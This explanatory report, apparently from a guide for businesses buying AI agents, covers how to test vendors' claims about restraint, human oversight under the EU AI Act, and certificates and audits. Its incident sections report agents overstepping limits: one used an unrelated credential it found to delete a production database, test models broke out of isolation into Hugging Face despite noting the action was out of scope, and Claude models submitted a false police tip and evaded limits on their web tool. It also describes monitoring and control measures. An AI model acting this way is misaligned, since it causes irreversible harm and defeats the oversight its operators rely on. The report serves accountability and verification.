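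| Time per review | Whether reviewers have time to open the order, which they don't in three seconds |
| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever say no, though the right rate depends on how many requests are bad |
| Catch rate on planted errors | How many bad refunds reviewers stop |
| Time to stop | How much the agent does after someone presses the button: at one refund every two seconds, a 30-second delay lets through 15 more |
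| Whether a stopped action can be undone | Whether the retailer can cancel a pending payment or has to ask the customer for the money back |

The vendor can measure how long its stop control takes and make sure its logs record each review. But the retailer's employees do the reviewing, so the vendor can't know their catch rate in advance. It can promise that its product lets a human take control, but it can't promise that someone will always do so.

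The retailer can measure the catch rate by mixing 50 invalid refunds into the approval queue over several weeks, with the payment software set to block them even if an employee approves them. If employees catch 30, the catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. The employees should know that the queue contains invalid refunds planted as a test but not which refunds are planted, just as auditors in Gujarat knew that back-checks would happen but not where.

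Some of the planted refunds should arrive late in a shift, when people are tired. Others, such as a third refund on the same sofa, should look harmless until the employee checks the history.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, normally the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

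The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They also need a stop button or a similar way to halt the system "in a safe state". For a payment agent, that would presumably mean leaving no transfer half-finished. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

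The deployer has its own duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. An employer that gave one untrained employee 2,000 approvals a day would struggle to meet these duties, even if the provider had built a good stop button.

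The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes responsibility for this problem as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. Awareness may not be enough, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still approve the fiftieth request without reading it. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

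These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products EU safety law already regulates.

An agent that only handles furniture refunds probably won't count as high-risk even then. The retailer can still borrow from both articles when it negotiates the contract. It could require the vendor to provide a stop control that works within five seconds and logs that record who approved each refund. It could also name the employees who will approve refunds.

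## Testing claims about restraint

Nobody at the furniture retailer reviews refunds below $200, so for those the retailer relies on the vendor's claim that the agent "acts only within its permissions". This is a restraint claim about a product, and a buyer can test much of it. AI companies also make restraint claims about themselves, such as a pledge to hold back a model that fails its safety tests. Outsiders have to judge these claims by their wording and by what the company did later.

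### Instructed and enforced limits

A vendor can stop an agent from deleting customer records by writing "never delete a customer record" in the agent's instructions, or by giving the agent a credential (a digital key that other software checks) that doesn't allow deletion. Only the restricted credential still prevents deletion if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. The safety researcher whose agent deleted her emails after she told it to "confirm before acting" had first tried it on a dummy inbox. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), she said the agent lost the instruction because her real inbox was so big. A short trial wouldn't have revealed this problem.

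Enforced limits can also fail, because a credential may allow more than anyone intended. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, describes such a case from April 2026 in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, which hosted the data.

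The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a credential failed. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete what it took to be the problem. The second credential was meant for managing web addresses, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting live data and didn't ask for confirmation.

When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a written instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request, and said that it had violated every principle it was given. But git is a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent deleted the database by sending a request to a hosting company, so it could have followed that instruction exactly and still done so. The agent's explanation is also weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible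 one whether or not it is correct.

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* points out that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment, so the company may be partly responsible. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied publicly and helped restore the data within an hour of joining the discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Most of the other details come from the founder, a customer with a grievance against both vendors.

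Amazon blamed access rights in a similar dispute. ICAEW recounts a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, disrupted one of its cloud systems for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon replied that the cause was "a misconfigured role", which could have led to the same problem with any other tool or a person typing commands. If Amazon is right, the agent had more access than it should have, and only the model's judgement had prevented the damage before then.

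The PocketOS agent arguably stayed within its permissions, since the credential it used allowed deletion. The refund vendor's claim would have been true of that agent too. The retailer therefore needs to know what the permissions are, including those of any other credential the agent could find.

### Checking limits without the agent

The retailer can test an enforced limit without involving the agent. On a test copy of its systems, it uses the agent's credential to send forbidden requests directly to the payment and order software, such as a $201 refund, a change to a customer's bank details, or the deletion of an order. If a request succeeds, only the model's compliance prevents that action. One attempt per action is usually enough, because ordinary software responds the same way each time. The retailer should then search the files and mailboxes that the agent can read for other credentials,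 and repeat the test with any it finds.

Access rights are weaker evidence of whether an agent exceeds its task. The refund agent has to read orders, so its credential probably opens every order in the system, including those of customers who never asked for a refund. The vendor could narrow this access by issuing a separate credential for each case, valid for one order and for ten minutes. Otherwise, the retailer has to check the logs and investigate if, for example, the agent opened 2,300 orders in a week when it handled only 500 cases.

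A promise not to train on customer data is the hardest to check, because the agent would behave the same either way. The retailer could plant a fictional customer with an odd name and address in its records, and later ask the vendor's newer models to complete the address. If a model gets it right, it was almost certainly trained on the record, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the vendor kept its promise, because models can repeat only a small part of their training data.

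So the retailer mostly depends on the contract. The promise has to cover the vendor, the AI laboratory and any other company that handles the data. It should specify whether "training" includes building filters and tests, and whether employees may read customers' conversations. A vendor that doesn't train on data may still store it. Salesforce's promise of "zero data retention" by outside model providers goes further, because a laboratory can't later train on data it didn't keep.

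### What OpenAI reported about Hugging Face

Model developers have had failures of restraint as well, and some of the most detailed accounts are their own.

OpenAI promises business customers that agents on its Frontier platform act "without over-permissioning or added risk". For its own research, it relied on isolated test environments. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of one it described as "highly isolated" and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were searching for the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking.

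OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, shows that the isolation had failed eight weeks before the "highly isolated" statement. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity at the time. OpenAI writes that the activity's significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. About two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained limited private data and the credentials to several internal systems.

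Some agents refused to take part in the attack. Others wrote in their reasoning that it was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued anyway. A model can therefore recognize a limit and still cross it, which is a reason not to rely on the model alone.

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test. That is a big improvement but not a guarantee. If an agent misbehaved in 5 per cent of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave five cases in every 10,000 runs.

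OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the investigation.

OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly. It requires monitoring for all training runs and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

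### What Anthropic reported about Claude

Anthropic described new protections shortly before it reported further problems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. On 9 September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had reached outside systems during security tests, and judged that such behaviour was "unlikely to arise in ordinary use".

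A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four other kinds of action. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that one form was a false murder tip to the police and others were visa applications.

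Anthropic says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier incidents, so they don't directly contradict its September judgement. But they came from internal use as well as tests. They also don't show that the August classifier failed, because it looks for escapes from a test environment, and a model with permitted web access can fill in a form without escaping.

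Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This replaced a limit that depended partly on the model's judgement with one enforced by the network.

### How much credit a confession deserves

These reports are evidence of candour as well as failure. A buyer who preferred vendors with fewer published incidents would favour companies that never looked for any, or that found some and kept quiet.

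How much credit a company deserves for disclosing an incident depends partly on what outsiders already knew. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in one of its tests. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the institute published a second report. Readers can compare Anthropic's account with the institute's reports, including the number of runs in which the actions occurred, 9 out of 43.

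Companies also choose what their reports include. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations affected in its October cases, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records, but OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. He found far more revealing the separate investigation that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published on the same day.

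Companies may also have less choice about disclosing incidents in the future. Stan reports that the White House now requires disclosure, but IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes only a directive that AI companies secure their systems. Once a company has to report incidents, its reports are weaker evidence that it is honest, and failing to report is stronger evidence that it isn't.

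### Four questions about a pledge

A pledge about a company's future conduct can't be tested by attacking an agent. But a reader can check whether anyone could ever tell that the company had broken it, which requires four things:

- a measurable trigger, such as a test score above which the company must act
- a date by which it must act
- a checker who doesn't depend on the company's word
- a cost for breaking the pledge

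The promise "We will never release an unsafe agent" has no number, no date, no outside checker and no consequence for breaking it. The missed emissions targets that nobody noticed usually had a number and a date, but no outside checker and no consequence for missing them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Other companies, including Salesforce, joined later, bringing the total to 16.

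In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies was meeting them. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

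As with a blank in the AI Agent Index, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The scores also date from 2025, so they don't show what the companies disclose now. But the study shows that the commitments required little proof, so the public record might look the same whether a company kept a promise in full or ignored it.

### A safety framework that changed

A company can also rewrite a pledge before it has to act on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause the development of more powerful models, or delay releasing them, if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development in some circumstances. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds risk reports, which Anthropic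 says it publishes every three to six months.

Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on. It also said that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear-cut than it had hoped, which made fixed thresholds hard to apply. The second reason deserves some weight, because a company can't reliably stop at a threshold if it can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

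Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when competitors don't stop. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, welcomed the reports but told *TIME* that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. By the four-part test, the revision weakened the trigger and added dates.

Companies sometimes hold back without a binding pledge. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, slowed some releases, and signed a joint letter on "pacing" development. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how long a pause lasted and what it covered.

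### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

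1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

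This is more than Responsible Care asked of chemical companies in its first decade, when no outsider had to check anything. It also goes beyond the 2023 commitments by asking for an auditor of the controls themselves. Such an auditor at OpenAI in May might have asked why the company's monitoring didn't cover the tests that went wrong.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

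Neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions a deadline for the first audit or a duty to publish the results. The auditors report to the board committee, so a company could fulfil the accord without showing its customers any findings. The October reports on Claude Mythos 5 are not a substitute, because the institute investigated one model's behaviour in one set of tests, whereas the accord's auditor is supposed to assess a company's controls as a whole.

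| Pledge | Trigger | Date | Checker | Cost written into the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitment to test models | A new release, but no score that it must reach | Before release | Outside testers for some of the work, but nobody to confirm that the company kept its word | None |
| Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy | Capability thresholds | When a model reached one | Mainly Anthropic | None |
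| Anthropic's 2026 revision | Largely the judgement of its leaders | Risk reports every three to six months | Mainly Anthropic | None |
| 2026 White House accord | Training or deploying an advanced model | None reported | An outside auditor and a board committee | None |

The accord is of limited use to the furniture retailer. Of the four large agent vendors whose claims appear at the beginning, only OpenAI signed it, and it covers models, not the agents that other companies build on them. If the refund vendor advertises that its model comes from a signatory, the retailer learns nothing about the agent's access to its payment system.

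The retailer can ask the vendor for a better pledge of its own:

> Before each new version goes live, an outside laboratory that the customer has approved will send it 3,000 invalid refund requests. If the agent pays more than 15 of them, the vendor will not release that version to the customer. The laboratory will send the customer its results at least 14 days before release. If the vendor releases a version without a passing result, the customer may cancel and recover the last three months' fees.

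The vendor may refuse, or offer 30 failures instead of 15. Either way, the retailer learns how much risk the vendor will put in writing.

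## Certificates and outside audits for AI agents

The refund vendor may refuse to put a failure rate in its contract and instead send the furniture retailer a folder of certificates and reports. Many vendors have such a folder ready because customers' security teams ask for it. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents in their index, but documented third-party testing for only three.

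### What is in the folder

| Document | What it examines | Period covered | Who examines it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I report | The design of the vendor's controls over customer data | A single date | An accounting firm | Usually nothing without a confidentiality agreement |
| SOC 2 Type II report | The design of those controls and whether they worked | Usually 3 to 12 months | An accounting firm | Usually nothing without a confidentiality agreement |
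| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | How the company manages information security | Three years, with yearly visits | A certification body | The certificate and its scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI | Three years, with yearly visits | A certification body | The certificate and its scope |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The controls around particular agents, and how the agents respond to attacks | One year, with tests every quarter | An auditor for the controls, and the standard's owner for the attacks | An entry in a public registry |
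| Penetration-test summary | Whether hired hackers could break into the product | A few days or weeks | A security firm | Whatever the vendor releases |
| Third-party model evaluation | What the underlying model can do, or what attackers can make it do | One version of the model | A research group, company or government institute | Often a report or a summary by the developer |

The vendor normally pays for everything except the model evaluation. The model's developer usually arranges that evaluation, though a government institute may cover its own costs.

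### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on the measures, or "controls", a company uses to protect its customers' data. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports.

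Suppose the refund vendor requires two engineers to approve any change to the agent's instructions. For a Type I report, the accountant checks that this control exists and makes sense on a particular date, such as 1 June. For a Type II report, the accountant also checks whether staff followed it over several months, for example by picking 25 changes and looking for both approvals.

A Type II report is much better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the approved instructions stop fraud. If two engineers approved a change that made the agent pay every refund requested, the approval control would still have worked as designed.

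Some vendors call themselves "SOC 2 compliant", although "compliance" is not a term used in SOC 2 examinations. A SOC 2 report can list controls that failed, so the retailer should ask for the whole report.

Dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect the evidence for a SOC 2 report. The tools save accountants from sorting through screenshots, but some of the companies promise a report within weeks or even hours and refer clients to accounting firms that will sign it. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, says of some firms' work: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same." Schellman competes with those firms for clients.

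Referrals make the auditor's conflict of interest worse. An accountant may lose one fee by annoying a client with a report of a failed control, but may lose hundreds by annoying a platform that refers clients. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* advises accountants who have business arrangements with tool providers to examine the terms closely.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that one of these platforms, Delve, produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped them. Shnider (2026), an executive at a competing assessor, highlights the claims that nearly 500 accounts had identical risk assessments and that some clients had minutes of board meetings that never took place. The allegations remain unproven, and the law firm Jackson Lewis notes in *The Delve Scandal* (2026) that Delve disputes them.

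Accounting firms undergo peer review, in which another accountant inspects a sample of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026, which warns that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, the reviewer may compare about five of its reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across them, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work did not meet professional standards.

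Peer review is the closest thing in the folder to the back-checks in Gujarat, but it is weaker. A peer reviewer reads the auditor's file and doesn't go back to the client to repeat the measurements, so fabricated results could pass if they were varied enough. Accounting firms also generally choose their own peer reviewers. The AICPA partly makes up for this by having experts recheck some of the reviewers' work.

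### What the two ISO certificates cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Like ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 14001, it is a standard for management systems.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the documents and design of the AI management system, then checks whether the company operates it effectively. The certificate lasts three years if the company passes an audit each year. If the refund vendor updates its agent every month, one certificate will span 36 versions.

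The certificate stays valid when the vendor replaces the model behind its agent. The vendor only has to follow its own procedures for the change, which might require a risk assessment and a manager's signature. An auditor could approve both without testing how the agent handles a refund request.

The retailer should also compare the certificate's scope with what it is buying. If the scope reads "development of customer service software at the Dublin office" and a team in Lisbon builds the refund agent, the certificate doesn't cover the agent.

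iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including technical competence, impartiality and handling conflicts of interest. Competence matters, since better-trained audit teams found more violations in supply-chain factories. But the company seeking the certificate still chooses and pays the certifier.

### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

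AIUC-1 comes closer to answering the retailer's question because it requires tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, launched the standard in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, to build "insurance, audit, and certification infrastructure" for agents.

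The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, then helps the vendor fix them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts, misuses its tools or obeys hidden instructions. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

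Schellman, the first firm authorised to carry out these audits, presents itself as an independent assessor with no conflicts of interest. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors must review the agent's code, configuration and logs, which goes well beyond a questionnaire. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also advertises the certification.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser sees several weaknesses in the certification. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to put forward. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the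 companies they rated.

AIUC also tests agents after advising their vendors on how to pass. The advice is useful if it fixes real weaknesses, but an evaluator that helped with the fixes has a reason to conclude that they worked. Certified companies influence the standard too. Intercom, whose agent Fin holds the certificate, calls itself a "founding technical contributor." Its engineers may know more about attacks on customer service agents than most auditors do, but they have an interest in requirements that Fin can meet.

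AIUC-1 handles product changes better than the other certificates. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that a certificate lasts 12 months and that keeping it requires new tests at least every three months. A vendor that changed its model the day after a test could still sell the new version as certified for most of a quarter. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls.

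Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* mentions more than 5,000 simulated attacks, but that number means little without the share of attacks that succeeded.

### One certificate, read closely

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, holds an AIUC-1 certificate dated 26 February 2026. The public record, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026), names the company, describes its business, and gives the certificate's date and the version of the standard (1.0). It says AIUC-1 certifies "a specific AI system or product", but doesn't identify which of UiPath's systems or products the certificate covers.

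IT Brief New Zealand gives some of the missing details. It reports that the scope included Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot, that Schellman carried out the audit, and that AIUC-1 uses more than 2,000 risk scenarios.

UiPath's customers use its software to build their own agents. An insurer might build one that reads claims and a shop might build one that pays refunds, with different tools and permissions. The auditor can't have examined every agent customers might build, so even with the product names, the certificate is weak evidence about any one of them.

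The registry entry also doesn't list product versions or underlying models. It mentions quarterly "red teaming", in which testers attack the system, but gives no dates or results. A reader can't tell from the entry whether UiPath has passed every test since February or what would have happened if it had failed one.

A journalist who has only the registry can confirm little more than that UiPath holds a certificate. None of this suggests that the audit was poor, and a customer who asks may well get a detailed report.

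### Penetration tests and model evaluations

In a penetration test, a security firm usually spends a few days or weeks trying to break into the product. Traditional testers look for flaws such as a login page that accepts a forged password. They may never talk to the agent, so an agent that pays anyone who claims to be the chief executive could still pass.

The summary of an outside test should say whether the testers attacked the agent through messages and documents, what access they had, and which serious findings remain open. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, continues after the testers leave. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a bounty or another formal way to report flaws, though this doesn't show how many people look for them.

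A third-party model evaluation is often more searching, but it doesn't cover the tools and credentials that the refund vendor adds to the model.

### What happened to New York's hiring audits

New York City requires one kind of AI audit. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose people for jobs or promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the software for bias each year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the software.

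The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/50, or 0.6. The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only this kind of bias, so a tool could do well and still treat disabled applicants unfairly.

Few employers posted the audits or notices required by New York City's AI audit law. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black found published audits from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices.

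The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others could decide that theirs wasn't covered. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If software ranks 200 applicants for the furniture retailer and a manager says that the interview matters more, the retailer could conclude that the law doesn't apply and post nothing.

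The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years. The city's consumer protection department had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

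If a quarter of complaints reach the department and it notices one problem in 17, a complaint about a flawed audit has roughly a 1.5 per cent chance of leading to a finding. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, but as in Gujarat's old system, severe penalties do little to deter violations if nobody expects to pay them.

The Comptroller's second look at the same audits was similar to a back-check, but it tested the regulator. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations. It will route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

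### Who checks the auditors

The audit research gives reasons to ask who chooses the auditor, whether anyone repeats part of the audit, and what happens when the product changes.

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Second check | When the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor | Peer review of the accounting firm's files | The next report may cover the change |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | The vendor | An accreditation body oversees the certifier | The certificate stays valid if the vendor follows its procedures |
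| AIUC-1 | The vendor, though AIUC runs the attacks itself | AIUC accredits the auditors, but no outside body accredits AIUC's scheme | The next quarterly test should cover the change |
| Penetration test | The vendor | Usually none | The result may no longer apply |
| Model evaluation | Usually the model's developer | Sometimes a second evaluator | A new model needs a new evaluation |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The city's reviews, and once the Comptroller's | The next yearly audit should cover the change |

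None of them assigns auditors at random or routinely has someone repeat a sample of the measurements. A second laboratory could easily repeat a sample of the measurements made on an agent.

### Proposals for stronger audits

The best-known campaign for stronger AI audits focuses on the companies that develop the most advanced models. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that works on auditing methods and standards. Fortune (2026) sums up its aim as ending a system in which AI companies "grade their own homework". The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

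Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, wants auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such access would let them check how thoroughly a company tested a model before release. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss AVERI's case for auditing whole organisations instead of single models. An auditor who looked only at a finished model could miss that on-call staff had ignored an alert.

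*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proposal in detail, though it notes that its many co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. It suggests "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Like the distinction between limited and reasonable assurance, these levels would stop companies from presenting a brief review as a thorough one. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for leading developers.

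Auditors in Gujarat could enter every plant, yet many reported false readings. Access alone wouldn't ensure honest reports from the outside auditors that AI companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026. Someone would also have to decide who picks the auditors and who rechecks part of their work.

Some US state lawmakers have proposed licensing private verifiers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved bodies, which supporters call independent verification organisations, certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. Supporters argue that this protection gives developers a reason to accept scrutiny, and that private experts can update standards faster than a legislature can. However, verifiers might compete for clients by being lenient, and a lax certificate would do more damage than a lax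 SOC 2 report because it could also weaken an injured person's claim. The state would need to recheck the verifiers' work and withdraw licences from those that do it poorly.

The UK government has focused on auditors' skills. Its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance included plans for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million fund for new methods. Better-trained auditors would probably find more problems, but the roadmap didn't make audits compulsory or stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

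President Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, so a federal audit requirement looks unlikely for now. The Decoder suggests that large customers and insurers could push AI companies towards audits even without that requirement.

### Insurers as auditors

An insurer has a reason to check safety claims because it loses money if it believes a false one and the agent then causes a loss it has to cover. AIUC's founders make this argument in their own defence, since losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC.

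An insurer's incentive to demand repairs depends on the size of the policy. Suppose an insurer earns $20,000 a year from certifying and insuring a vendor, and the vendor's weak guardrails add a 4 per cent annual chance of a claim for the full amount of the policy. If the policy pays up to $1 million, the weakness costs the insurer $40,000 a year on average, so it should insist on repairs. If the limit is $250,000, the weakness costs only $10,000, and the insurer profits by ignoring it. The incentive is weaker still if another insurer bears the loss, or if the harm falls on people who never claim, such as customers whose addresses leak.

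Most insurers don't yet price agents' risks separately. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes an AIUC report whose co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents is in conventional policies, which weren't designed for them. AIUC has a stake in this figure because it would benefit if insurers bought its solution. But if the figure is roughly right, careless vendors often pay the same premiums as careful ones, so insurance does little to reward safety.

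*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of dedicated cover by 2030 if the industry shared incident data and agreed on standards. A serious obstacle, it says, is that most agents run on a few companies' models, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. Fire insurers can spread their risk across many cities, but an agent insurer can't do that if every customer uses the same model.

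Three large insurers, American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by S&P Global. Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has a policy that covers what its agents do for customers.

If the refund vendor advertises insurance, the retailer should ask to see the policy's limit and exclusions, and check whether it pays the retailer or only the vendor. A $100,000 policy that excludes fraud would be little help after an overnight run of false refunds. The retailer might learn more from the insurer's detailed questions about the agent, and the vendor's answers, than from the policy itself.

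### When the vendor says the report is confidential

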